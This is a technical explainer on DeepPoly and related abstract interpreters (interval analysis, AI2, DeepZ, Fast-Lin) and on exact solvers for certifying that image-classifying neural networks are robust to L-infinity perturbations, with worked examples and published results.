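# DeepPoly and related abstract interpreters for certifying neural networks against L-infinity perturbations

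## The certification problem and what an abstract interpreter computes

DeepPoly is a program that tries to prove that a neural network gives the right label to every input in a small region, such as all the slightly lighter and darker versions of one photograph. Singh, Gehr and colleagues at ETH Zurich introduced it in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). It is an abstract interpreter, which means that it takes a whole set of images at once, rather than one image as in an ordinary test, and computes a set that contains every output the network could produce on them. If every output in that set gives the right label, DeepPoly has certified the network for all the images.

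Abstract interpretation comes from software verification. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) traces it to work by Cousot and Cousot in the late 1970s and describes its use in aviation, where the Astrée analyser checks C programs of a few million lines for run-time errors. Neural networks are harder to verify because nobody can write down what they should compute. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a cat recogniser, which cannot be proved correct because there is no mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. But people can state narrower requirements precisely. The most studied is robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the answer.

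### A network as a short program

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, and a typical layer has two steps. In the affine step, each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant. The ReLU ("rectified linear unit") step then replaces every negative value with zero, computing max(0, x). The last layer usually has only the affine step. It produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

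Once training has fixed its weights, the network amounts to a program without loops. Singh and colleagues use a running example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each ranging from -1 to 1, and each formula in the table is one line of the program.

| Step | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| First affine step | x3 = x1 + x2 | x4 = x1 - x2 |
| First ReLU step | x5 = ReLU(x3) | x6 = ReLU(x4) |
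| Second affine step | x7 = x5 + x6 | x8 = x5 - x6 |
| Second ReLU step | x9 = ReLU(x7) | x10 = ReLU(x8) |
| Output step | x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 | x12 = x10 |

The outputs x11 and x12 are the scores of class 1 and class 2. On the input (0, 0), every variable is 0 except x11, which is 1, so the network chooses class 1. The certification problem is to determine whether the network chooses class 1 for every input in the square.

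### Why testing cannot settle it

Real networks often fail checks of this kind. An adversarial example is an input that differs very little from an ordinary one but gets a radically different output. Albarghouthi mentions slightly vandalized stop signs that a vehicle's vision system fails to detect.

Checking robustness by computer requires a precise definition of a small change. The usual choice is the L-infinity ball of radius ε around an input x, which contains all inputs x' with |x'_i - x_i| ≤ ε in every coordinate i. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 lets every pixel change independently by up to a tenth of the full brightness range. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman et al., 2018), a paper on an early abstract interpreter for neural networks, defines a network as locally robust when all samples in the neighbourhood of an input get the same label. Certifying that the answer is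 right requires a stricter definition, under which every input in the ball must get the correct label.

Margins express both demands. The margin over a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's. A network is locally robust at x in the stricter sense exactly when its margin over every rival is positive at every point of the ball. A digit classifier with ten classes therefore has nine margins to check. The running network has one, x11 - x12, and its square of inputs is the ball of radius 1 around (0, 0).

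Testing every point in the ball is infeasible. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, and Singh and colleagues note that even two possible values per pixel give 2^784 images, a number with 237 digits. Testing only the extreme images, where every pixel is at its lowest or highest value, still leaves 2^784 candidates, and the worst input may not be among them. For example, the margin max(0, x) + max(0, -x) - 0.5, for x between -1 and 1, is 0.5 at both ends but -0.5 at x = 0.

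Attack programs typically search for a misclassified image by following the gradient of the network's scores towards a wrong label. Finding one proves that the network is not robust, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that it is. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that several defences looked successful when published but later failed against a new class of attacks.

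### Sound steps make a sound analysis

An abstract interpreter must represent infinite sets in finite memory, so it stores descriptions of them. The descriptions it can store form its abstract domain. The simplest are boxes, which record a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The concretization γ(a) of a description a is the set of points that a describes.

This set is often larger than the one the analyst cares about. After the first affine step of the example network, the pairs (x3, x4) that allowed inputs produce fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (-2, 0) and (0, -2). The smallest box around the diamond has twice its area. It contains the point (2, 2), which would require x1 = 2, a value outside the input range. An analyser that stores only the box must treat such unreachable points as reachable in all later steps.

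For each operation f in the network, the analyser also needs an abstract transformer f#, a rule that turns a description of the operation's inputs into a description of its outputs. Write f(S) for the set of results of applying f to every member of a set S. The transformer is sound if

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every description a.

In words, the new description may contain points that f never produces, but it may not leave out any that f does produce.

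If each step of the analysis is sound, the analysis of the whole network is sound too. Suppose the input region X lies inside γ(a). Then f(X) lies inside f(γ(a)), which by soundness lies inside γ(f#(a)). Let b = f#(a), and let g be the next operation. Since f(X) lies inside γ(b), the same argument shows that g(f(X)) lies inside γ(g#(b)). Repeating this for each remaining operation gives a set that contains every output the network can produce on X. If all margins are positive throughout that set, they are positive on X.

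Albarghouthi likens proofs about networks to Alan Turing's 1949 proof of a factorial program, which proved a lemma for each instruction and then combined the lemmas. This way, each rule needs only one soundness proof. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) relies on this when it checks an abstract transformer on a small symbolic network to establish soundness for networks of any size and layout.

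Soundness does not require the sets to be small, however. A transformer that always allowed any value would be sound but useless. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) explains that there is in general no single best sound transformer, because a more expressive domain is usually more precise but takes longer to compute. Most of the research since 2018 has sought a better tradeoff between precision and computing time.

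### What a failed proof means

When the final set contains a point with a negative margin, that point may come from a real input or may have been introduced by over-approximation. The analyser cannot distinguish the two cases, so it returns "unknown", never "unsafe". Singh and colleagues say that DeepPoly is "unable to prove" a property when the analysis fails. Urban and Miné call a failed proof of a true property a false alarm.

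Attacks and certificates together bound a network's adversarial error, which is the share of test images that it misclassifies for at least one perturbation in the ball. Each successful attack raises the lower bound, and each certificate reduces the upper bound. Tjeng and colleagues collected both bounds for a range of MNIST classifiers, using projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong gradient-based attack, for the lower bounds and certification methods from 2017 and 2018 for the upper bounds. They then narrowed the gap with an exact solver.

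| Network and training | ε | Lower limit from PGD | Upper limit from earlier certificates | Error according to the exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained on attacks | 0.1 | 9.03% | 15.41% | 9.74% |
| One hidden layer of 500 neurons, trained with a semidefinite bound | 0.1 | 11.51% | 34.77% | 14.36% to 30.81% |
| Larger convolutional network, trained with a linear-programming bound | 0.3 | 19.70% | 41.98% | 24.12% to 24.19% |
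| Smaller convolutional network, trained with a linear-programming bound | 0.4 | 39.22% | 62.49% | 48.98% |

On the first network, the attack and the certificate left 6.38% of the images undecided. The solver found adversarial examples for about a ninth of these and proved the rest robust. The true error in the third and fourth rows is also closer to the attack's figure than to the certificate's. Low certified scores in this period were therefore often due more to loose analysis than to fragile networks. The attacks could also be inaccurate, and on the last network PGD underestimated the true error by nearly ten percentage points.

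### The exact solvers of 2017

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it can prove every property that is true. Abstract interpreters of the kind described so far are sound but not complete. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes a trade-off in which practical tools usually give up one of soundness, completeness or finishing in reasonable time. The exact solvers are not guaranteed to finish in reasonable time.

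*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) searches the region for an input that violates the property. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the property holds. The algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear constraints. It represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU equation, and repairs the violations one by one. After five repairs to the same ReLU, the solver splits the problem into two cases, in each of which the ReLU is linear. In one case the input is at least zero and the output equals it; in the other the input is at most zero and the output is zero.

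With n ReLUs there can be 2^n combinations of branches. Reluplex avoids most of them in practice, but Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is very unlikely to exist. Their proof uses ReLUs to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a classic hard problem in logic, into a question about a network. For example, if q1, q2 and q3 are each 0 or 1, the logical "or" of the three is 1 - max(0, 1 - q1 - q2 - q3), which is 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise.

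The test networks came from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and had 300 ReLUs each. Proving one property on 41 of them took Reluplex 394,517 seconds (about 110 hours) and 1.5 million splits, and it timed out on four more. The running time also depended heavily on the radius. At one test point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the label stays the same within a radius of 0.01, but 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for a radius of 0.1.

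Tjeng and colleagues took a different route to exactness, mixed-integer programming, in which some variables may take only whole-number values. They first compute bounds l ≤ x ≤ u on the input of each ReLU. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU is stable: its behaviour is linear over the whole region and needs no case distinction. If l < 0 < u, it is unstable, and the solver adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with four constraints on the output y:

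y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x - l·(1 - a).

Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and setting a = 1 forces y = x, so the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly. Searching over the values of a takes most of the computation.

This explains why the number of neurons is a poor predictor of running time. Two of their MNIST networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs. One averaged 121 unstable ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. The solver could also rule out more rival labels in advance on the faster network. They also handled a network of 107,496 units, hitting the time limit on only 0.31% of images, but that result is less impressive than it sounds because the network mislabelled 73% of the unperturbed test images. Urban and Miné still wrote in 2021 that complete methods generally need several hours for networks with hundreds or thousands of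 neurons. They add that the guarantees typically assume exact real arithmetic and ignore the rounding that computers do.

An abstract interpreter avoids the search. It covers both cases of an unstable ReLU with one larger, simpler set, called a relaxation, then proceeds to the next operation.

### The exact answer for the running network

The running network is small enough to split by hand. Since x5 and x6 are never negative, neither is their sum x7, and so x9 = x7. The term x10 appears in both outputs and cancels in the difference, which leaves

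x11 - x12 = 1 + max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 - x2).

Two ReLUs remain, and they give four cases.

| x3 = x1 + x2 | x4 = x1 - x2 | Margin x11 - x12 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | at least 0 | 1 + 2·x1 | 1 to 3 |
| at least 0 | at most 0 | 1 + x1 + x2 | 1 to 3 |
| at most 0 | at least 0 | 1 + x1 - x2 | 1 to 3 |
| at most 0 | at most 0 | 1 | 1 |

The exact range of the margin is [1, 3], so the network assigns class 1 to every point in the square. Any sound analyser must return an interval that contains [1, 3], and it certifies the network if the lower end of that interval is above zero. The computed lower bound can therefore be almost a full unit below the true minimum and still certify the network.

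Bounding the two outputs separately would lose more than that, even if the bounds were exact. Over the square, the exact range of x11 is [1, 5] and that of x12 is [0, 2]. Subtracting the largest x12 from the smallest x11 gives -1, and the proof fails, because the calculation pairs an x11 from one input with an x12 from another. Singh and colleagues avoid this by adding a line to the program, x13 = x11 - x12, and bounding x13 directly. This helps only if the analyser has tracked how both outputs depend on the same inputs.

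## Intervals and zonotopes, the first analysers of 2018

The box is the abstract domain that takes the least computation, because it stores only two numbers for each neuron. Interval analysis, or interval bound propagation, computes each layer's box from the previous layer's box. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) describes each new box as the smallest one that encloses the transformed box from the previous layer.

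### The interval rules

Suppose an affine step computes y = b + w1·x1 + ... + wn·xn, and each input x_i lies between l_i and u_i. To make y as small as possible, take the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative weight:

lower bound of y = b + (sum of w_i·l_i over positive w_i) + (sum of w_i·u_i over negative w_i).

The upper bound of y has the same form with l_i and u_i exchanged. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

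Both rules give the exact range of a single neuron when its inputs vary independently. Neurons in the same layer rarely vary independently, because they depend on the same inputs. For example, if x ranges over [0, 2], x - x is always 0, but the interval rule treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and returns [-2, 2].

The running network shows the effect twice. The last row of the table is the margin, x13.

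| Variable | Interval analysis | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| x3 and x4 | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] |
| x5 and x6 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 = x5 + x6 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x8 = x5 - x6 | [-2, 2] | [-2, 2] |
| x9 = ReLU(x7) | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x10 = ReLU(x8) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
| x12 = x10 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x13 = x11 - x12 | [-1, 7] | [1, 3] |

The intervals first lose precision at x7, whose upper bound of 4 requires x3 and x4 both to be 2. No input reaches that corner of the box around the diamond. They lose precision again at the margin, where subtracting two separate intervals allows x10 to be 0 when bounding x11 and 2 when bounding x12. The resulting lower bound of -1 is negative, so the proof fails.

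*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) avoids the loss at the margin by merging the last affine step with the property to be proved, so that the analyser bounds one combined expression. Here x10 cancels, so the merged expression is x13 = x9 + 1, and its interval is [1, 5]. Intervals can therefore certify this network, but only after this merge.

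Merging doesn't help in the hidden layers, where ReLUs separate one affine step from the next. The bound on x7 is still 4, so interval analysis can't prove that x7 stays below 3.5, even though it never exceeds 2. In a deep network, this imprecision accumulates from layer to layer.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. Their result for networks with one hidden layer is stronger. For any radius α below 1, they construct a set of points, each 2 apart, such that interval analysis cannot prove any one-hidden-layer network robust at radius α around all of them. The balls around these points don't overlap, so the failure comes from the analysis and the architecture, not from contradictory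 labels. The number of points needed grows at most in proportion to 1/α.

Interval analysis needs only about as much compute as two ordinary runs of the network, so many researchers still use it during training.

### AI2 and its choice of domains

AI2, which Gehr and colleagues published in 2018, brought abstract interpretation to networks of realistic size. An earlier abstraction-based method, from 2010, had succeeded only on a network with six neurons. AI2 works with any abstract domain that supports a few basic operations, and its implementation uses boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra from Apron, an existing library for program analysis.

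A zonotope expresses every variable as a centre plus fixed multiples of noise variables, each of which ranges over [-1, 1]. Several variables can share the same noise variable, and this is how a zonotope records dependence. In the running network, let x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. The first affine step gives

x3 = e1 + e2 and x4 = e1 - e2.

As e1 and e2 vary, the pair (x3, x4) fills exactly the diamond that a box could only enclose. Affine steps are exact in this domain because adding and scaling such expressions gives another expression of the same kind. The interval for a variable is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its noise coefficients. An L-infinity ball is a zonotope with one noise variable of coefficient ε per pixel.

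Polyhedra allow arbitrary linear inequalities between variables and are more precise than boxes or zonotopes. Gehr and colleagues compare the three domains on the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). Their box around these points contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, their zonotope seven and their polyhedron five. However, polyhedra require too much computation for neural networks. AI2 needed several days with them on even the smallest test networks, and Singh and colleagues explain in the DeepPoly paper that the number of constraints can grow exponentially.

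AI2 handles ReLUs one neuron at a time. Write a for the current description and x_i for the neuron. AI2 splits a into a part where x_i is at least zero and a part where it is negative, sets x_i to zero in the negative part, and combines the results:

new description = (a ⊓ {x_i ≥ 0}) ⊔ g_i(a ⊓ {x_i < 0}).

Meet, written ⊓, returns a description that contains the intersection of two sets, and join, written ⊔, returns one that contains their union. The function g_i sets the i-th coordinate to zero. If a domain has a sound meet, a sound join and a sound rule for affine steps, the whole ReLU rule is sound. Many image networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. It fits the same scheme, with one case for each position where the maximum could be.

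This generality makes the analysis less precise. Part of a zonotope is usually not a zonotope, and neither is the union of two, so both meet and join add points that no input can reach. Gehr and colleagues give an example with a one-layer network that computes ReLU(2·x1 - x2) and ReLU(x2) on the four points above. AI2 proves that the second output is at least as large as the first, but it cannot prove that the first output is non-negative, which is true of every ReLU output by definition.

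AI2 can lose less precision by postponing joins. It keeps a set of up to N zonotopes, whose union is the current description. When the set has more than N, AI2 joins the two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres, and repeats this until N remain.

### What AI2 could prove

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on brightening rather than on L-infinity balls. In brightening, every pixel with a value of at least 1 - δ can independently take any value from its original value to 1, while all other pixels stay fixed. In one image of an 8, with δ = 0.085, only 84 of the 784 pixels could change. AI2's success rates are therefore not comparable with rates for L-infinity balls, where every pixel can change.

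The tests used ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image was tested with six values of δ, for a total of 60 properties per dataset. The choice of domain greatly affected how many properties AI2 could prove. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, it proved 11 of the 60 with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. On the CIFAR-10 network of the same shape, the figures were 25 and 35. On a convolutional MNIST network, AI2 proved nothing with boxes for δ of 0.025 or more, but with zonotopes it proved 80% of the properties at both 0.025 and 0.045.

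AI2 also handled networks too large for Reluplex, the exact solver. The two programs proved roughly the same properties on MNIST networks with up to 600 neurons, but on larger ones Reluplex often reached the one-hour limit. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 with sets of 64 zonotopes proved 57 properties and Reluplex proved 3. With nine layers, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex none, although Reluplex found counterexamples to some of the remaining properties. On the convolutional networks, which had up to 53,000 neurons, AI2 took at most 1.5 minutes per property for MNIST and at most an hour for CIFAR-10.

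Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare training methods meant to defend against attacks. For each of 20 images, they searched for the longest line that AI2 could certify in the direction a one-step gradient attack would push the image. The average length was 0.026 for the undefended network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two defences that add an attack term to the training loss, and 0.209 for training on a multi-step attack. A line is a tiny part of the ball around an image, so these certificates rule out very few attacks.

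### DeepZ's rule for ReLU

Later in 2018, most of the same group presented DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. DeepZ keeps AI2's zonotopes but replaces the slow splitting and joining with a formula, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues derive by finding the zonotope that fits most closely around the graph of a ReLU.

A stable ReLU needs no approximation, so DeepZ either copies the input's expression or sets the output to zero. For an unstable ReLU with input x and output y, DeepZ approximates y by λ·x plus a constant plus a multiple of one new noise variable. In the x-y plane, this form gives a parallelogram with vertical sides at x = l and x = u and two other sides of slope λ. The parallelogram must contain the graph of ReLU between x = l and x = u.

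Take a slope between 0 and 1 and consider the difference ReLU(x) - λ·x. It equals -λ·l at the left end, falls to 0 at x = 0, and rises to (1 - λ)·u at the right end. So the lower line can be y = λ·x, and the vertical distance between the two lines must be at least

h(λ) = max(-λ·l, (1 - λ)·u).

The area of the parallelogram is h(λ)·(u - l), so the smallest height gives the smallest area. Since l is negative, -λ·l increases with λ, while (1 - λ)·u decreases. The larger of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal, which happens at

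λ = u/(u - l).

Slopes below 0 or above 1 need an even greater height. At the best slope, the height is -u·l/(u - l). DeepZ places the centre of the output halfway between the lines and lets the new noise variable cover the distance to each of them:

y = λ·x + μ + μ·e_new, where μ = -u·l/(2·(u - l)).

If the slope were 0, the parallelogram would be the rectangle 0 ≤ y ≤ u, which the interval rule uses. This rectangle is larger and omits the term λ·x, so it keeps no information about how y depends on earlier neurons.

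The formula is sound for all variables together as well as for the pair (x, y). Any real input fixes the values of the existing noise variables, which determine x. Some value of e_new between -1 and 1 then makes y equal to ReLU(x). No other variable's expression has to change, so DeepZ can process all the neurons of a layer in parallel.

DeepZ has a similar rule for sigmoid and tanh, two older activation functions with S-shaped graphs. It bounds the function between two parallel lines whose slope is the smaller of the function's slopes at l and u. The function rises at least as fast as these lines everywhere between l and u, so the line through its left end point stays below it and the line through its right end point stays above it. Nearly every neuron adds a noise variable because these functions are curved everywhere.

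### DeepZ on the running network

The inputs are x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. Both x3 and x4 have bounds -2 and 2, so their ReLUs are unstable, with λ = 2/4 = 0.5 and μ = 4/8 = 0.5. These ReLUs introduce e3 and e4. In the next ReLU step, x7 has bounds -1 and 3, which give λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.375, and x8 again has bounds -2 and 2. These two ReLUs introduce e5 and e6.

| Variable | Expression | Interval |
|---|---|---|
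| x3 | e1 + e2 | [-2, 2] |
| x4 | e1 - e2 | [-2, 2] |
| x5 | 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3 | [-1, 2] |
| x6 | 0.5 + 0.5·e1 - 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e4 | [-1, 2] |
| x7 | 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4 | [-1, 3] |
| x8 | e2 + 0.5·e3 - 0.5·e4 | [-2, 2] |
| x9 | 1.125 + 0.75·e1 + 0.375·e3 + 0.375·e4 + 0.375·e5 | [-0.75, 3] |
| x10 | 0.5 + 0.5·e2 + 0.25·e3 - 0.25·e4 + 0.5·e6 | [-1, 2] |
| x11 | 2.625 + 0.75·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.625·e3 + 0.125·e4 + 0.375·e5 + 0.5·e6 | [-0.25, 5.5] |
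| x12 | the same as x10 | [-1, 2] |
| x13 | 2.125 + 0.75·e1 + 0.375·e3 + 0.375·e4 + 0.375·e5 | [0.25, 4] |

The margin is at least 0.25, so DeepZ certifies the network. The proof depends on e2 and e6 cancelling in the last row, which they do because x11 and x12 contain them with equal coefficients. Subtracting the intervals of x11 and x12 would have given a lower bound of -2.25 on the margin. The zonotope does the same algebra automatically as merging the last layer by hand, so the manual step is unnecessary here.

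The table also shows a weakness of DeepZ, which allows x5, x6, x9 and x10 to be negative even though ReLU outputs never are. This happens because the lower side of the parallelogram is below zero to the left of x = 0. As a result, DeepZ treats x7 as unstable, although it is never negative, and approximates a ReLU that it could have represented exactly.

This is why DeepZ's lower bound of 0.25 is worse than the bound of 1 from intervals with a merged last layer. A zonotope can reach 1 too. If the first two ReLUs use slope 0, then x5 = 1 + e3 and x6 = 1 + e4, so x7 = 2 + e3 + e4. This lies in [0, 4], so x9 = x7 and the margin is 3 + e3 + e4, which lies in [1, 5]. The lower bound is exact, even though the two parallelograms have twice the minimal area. Minimising area is a sensible local rule, but it does not guarantee the best bound on the margin. Singh and colleagues mention minimising the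 volume of the whole output zonotope instead, but reject this as too computationally demanding.

### Why Fast-Lin gives the same bounds

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced an algorithm called Fast-Lin that has no noise variables at all. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two linear functions of its input:

λ·x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ λ·(x - l), with λ = u/(u - l).

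These lines are the upper and lower sides of DeepZ's parallelogram. To bound a later neuron from below, Fast-Lin replaces each ReLU output by its lower line where its coefficient is positive and by its upper line where the coefficient is negative. It works back through the layers until only the network's inputs remain, then minimises the resulting linear expression over the ball. For an L-infinity ball, the minimum is the linear expression's value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

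To see that DeepZ and Fast-Lin agree, suppose the expression to be bounded contains c·y, where y is the output of an unstable ReLU. DeepZ substitutes c·(λ·x + μ + μ·e_new). If c is positive, the minimum is c·λ·x, at e_new = -1, which is Fast-Lin's lower line times c. If c is negative, the minimum is c·(λ·x + 2μ), at e_new = 1, which is Fast-Lin's upper line times c because 2μ = -λ·l. The coefficient of x is c·λ in both cases, so both methods pass the same coefficients to the previous layer, where the same argument applies. They also start from the same exact bounds in the first layer, so they compute the same l, u and λ for every later ReLU.

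On the running network, Fast-Lin needs only a few lines to find the lower bound:

x13 = x9 + 1 ≥ 0.75·x7 + 1 = 0.75·(x5 + x6) + 1

≥ 0.75·(0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4) + 1 = 0.75·x1 + 1 ≥ 0.25.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, place Fast-Lin and DeepZ in one family because each gives its upper and lower lines the same slope. Weng and colleagues point out that Wong and Kolter had reached the same procedure for computing layer bounds from a very different starting point, the dual of a linear program.

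DeepZ carries its noise variables through a single forward pass, whereas Fast-Lin works back to the inputs to bound each new layer. Singh and colleagues compared implementations of both on a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units. The two methods were equally precise, but DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster. AI2 was slower than both and proved significantly less. Fast-Lin's implementation supported only fully connected ReLU networks and, unlike DeepZ, ignored rounding errors.

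Because the bounds agree, Fast-Lin's experiments also indicate how tight DeepZ is on such networks. Weng and colleagues searched for the largest radius they could certify against one randomly chosen wrong label and averaged it over 100 MNIST test images. For the smallest networks, they could compare the result with the true radius computed by Reluplex.

| Network | Fast-Lin | Linear-programming solver | Exact radius | Best attack |
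|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 3 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0229 | 0.0241 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | too slow to compute | 0.1291 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | too slow to compute | 0.1484 |

On small networks, Fast-Lin certified about 40% of the true radius with two layers and about a third with three. On the large networks, a linear-programming solver certified radii about 10% greater than Fast-Lin's, but it took 20.8 seconds per image on the two-layer network, against 0.16 seconds for Fast-Lin. The gap between the certified radii and the best attack was much larger than that 10%. A good deal of this gap probably comes from loose bounds, since the attacks came fairly close to the true radius on the small networks.

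### DeepZ on large networks

DeepZ's best-known result is for ConvSuper, a convolutional MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units. Singh and colleagues used DeepZ to try to prove robustness in the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around each of the first 100 test images. It succeeded on 97% of them, taking 133 seconds per image on average.

| Dataset and network | Hidden units | ε | Verified robustness | Average time |
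|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST, Skip | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

All of these networks were trained with DiffAI, which uses an abstract interpreter to make networks easier to certify. The 97% therefore shows that DeepZ scales to a large network trained for certification, but it is little evidence of how DeepZ performs on ordinary networks of that size. Attack-based training helped less reliably. A fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained this way was hardly easier to certify than an undefended one.

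DeepZ's verification rate also depended on the activation function. On a medium-sized convolutional MNIST network, it verified 82% of the properties at ε = 0.1 with sigmoid activations but only 33% with tanh.

In the three ConvBig rows for MNIST, more ReLUs become unstable as the ball grows. Each adds a noise variable, and the running time rises from 5 to 17 seconds. Verified robustness falls from 97% to 37%, but DeepZ's results alone are not enough to determine how much of this drop reflects real adversarial examples. Some of it may come from imprecision in the analysis, since the DeepPoly paper reports that DeepZ can lose significant precision on larger perturbations.

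## DeepPoly, 2019: its constraints and propagation rules

In DeepZ, the lines above and below an unstable ReLU must have the same slope, because a zonotope can only add a fixed range of error to a linear expression. DeepZ therefore allows negative ReLU outputs. Singh and colleagues removed this restriction in DeepPoly, which has no noise variables and places each neuron between two linear functions of earlier neurons. These functions can have different slopes.

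### What DeepPoly stores for each neuron

Number the variables x1, x2, and so on in the order in which the network computes them, starting with the inputs. For each variable x_i, DeepPoly stores four things:

- a lower expression A_i(x) = v + (sum of w_j·x_j over j < i)
- an upper expression B_i(x) of the same form
- a number l_i, the lower bound
- a number u_i, the upper bound

The expressions for x_i can refer only to earlier variables. For an input, the expressions are constants, so A_1 = -1 and B_1 = 1 in the running example.

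The concretization of a description a is

γ(a) = the set of points x with A_i(x) ≤ x_i ≤ B_i(x) for every i.

DeepPoly's abstract element is a restricted polyhedron with at most 2n constraints for n variables. The general polyhedra that AI2 tried had no such limit.

DeepPoly maintains the invariant that every point x in γ(a) satisfies l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i for every i, so the numbers describe a box around γ(a). They add no information to the expressions, but they save time. To process a ReLU, DeepPoly needs lower and upper bounds on its input, which it can look up instead of deriving again.

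The soundness of the ReLU rule also depends on the invariant. The rule encloses the graph of ReLU between two lines that are valid only for inputs between l and u. If γ(a) contained a point outside that range, the lines might exclude the correct ReLU output at that point.

The invariant can force DeepPoly to record a looser bound than necessary. Suppose DeepPoly uses the constraint y ≥ x for a ReLU with input x and output y, and x can be as low as -1. The constraint allows y = -1, so DeepPoly must record -1 as the lower bound of y, even though ReLU outputs are never negative and 0 would be a correct bound. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* defines the concretization differently, as the set of points that satisfy both the expressions and the numeric bounds. Under that definition DeepPoly could safely record 0, because the bound itself would exclude the negative values.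 The two definitions give the same set as long as the invariant holds.

### Why there is only one lower line

For an unstable ReLU, the smallest convex region that contains the graph between l and u is a triangle. Three constraints define it:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·(x - l)/(u - l).

DeepPoly keeps the upper constraint but only one of the two lower ones. To see why, suppose it kept both. In the running network, x5 would have the lower bounds 0 and x3, and x6 would have the lower bounds 0 and x4. Their sum, x7, would then have four:

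x7 ≥ 0, x7 ≥ x3, x7 ≥ x4, x7 ≥ x3 + x4.

The largest of these four equals x7 at every input, but the number of constraints grows exponentially. If a neuron's expression has p variables with positive coefficients and q with negative coefficients, substituting two lower bounds for each variable gives 2^p lower constraints and 2^q upper constraints. A neuron with a hundred positive weights would have 2^100 lower constraints, and the next layer would multiply them again. With one lower line per ReLU, each substitution into an expression produces only one expression.

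### The ReLU rule

The rule for y = ReLU(x) has three cases, depending on the bounds l and u of the input.

| Bounds of x | Lower expression for y | Upper expression for y | Numerical bounds of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | [0, 0] |
| l ≥ 0 | x | x | [l, u] |
| l < 0 < u | λ·x | u·(x - l)/(u - l) | [λ·l, u] |

In the last case, any λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line. DeepPoly considers only 0 and 1, and takes the value that makes the area between the two lines smaller. It loses nothing in area by ignoring the values in between. The vertical distance between the lines is -λ·l at the left end and (1 - λ)·u at the right end, so the area is

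½·(u - l)·(-λ·l + (1 - λ)·u).

The area changes linearly with λ, so its minimum is at λ = 0 or λ = 1, where it equals ½·u·(u - l) and ½·(-l)·(u - l) respectively. DeepPoly therefore uses λ = 0 when u ≤ -l and λ = 1 otherwise.

DeepZ's parallelogram has the same upper line, with λ = u/(u - l), so its area is -u·l. DeepPoly's region is never larger than this, and it is smaller unless u = -l. For example, when l = -1 and u = 3, the area is 2 for DeepPoly and 3 for DeepZ.

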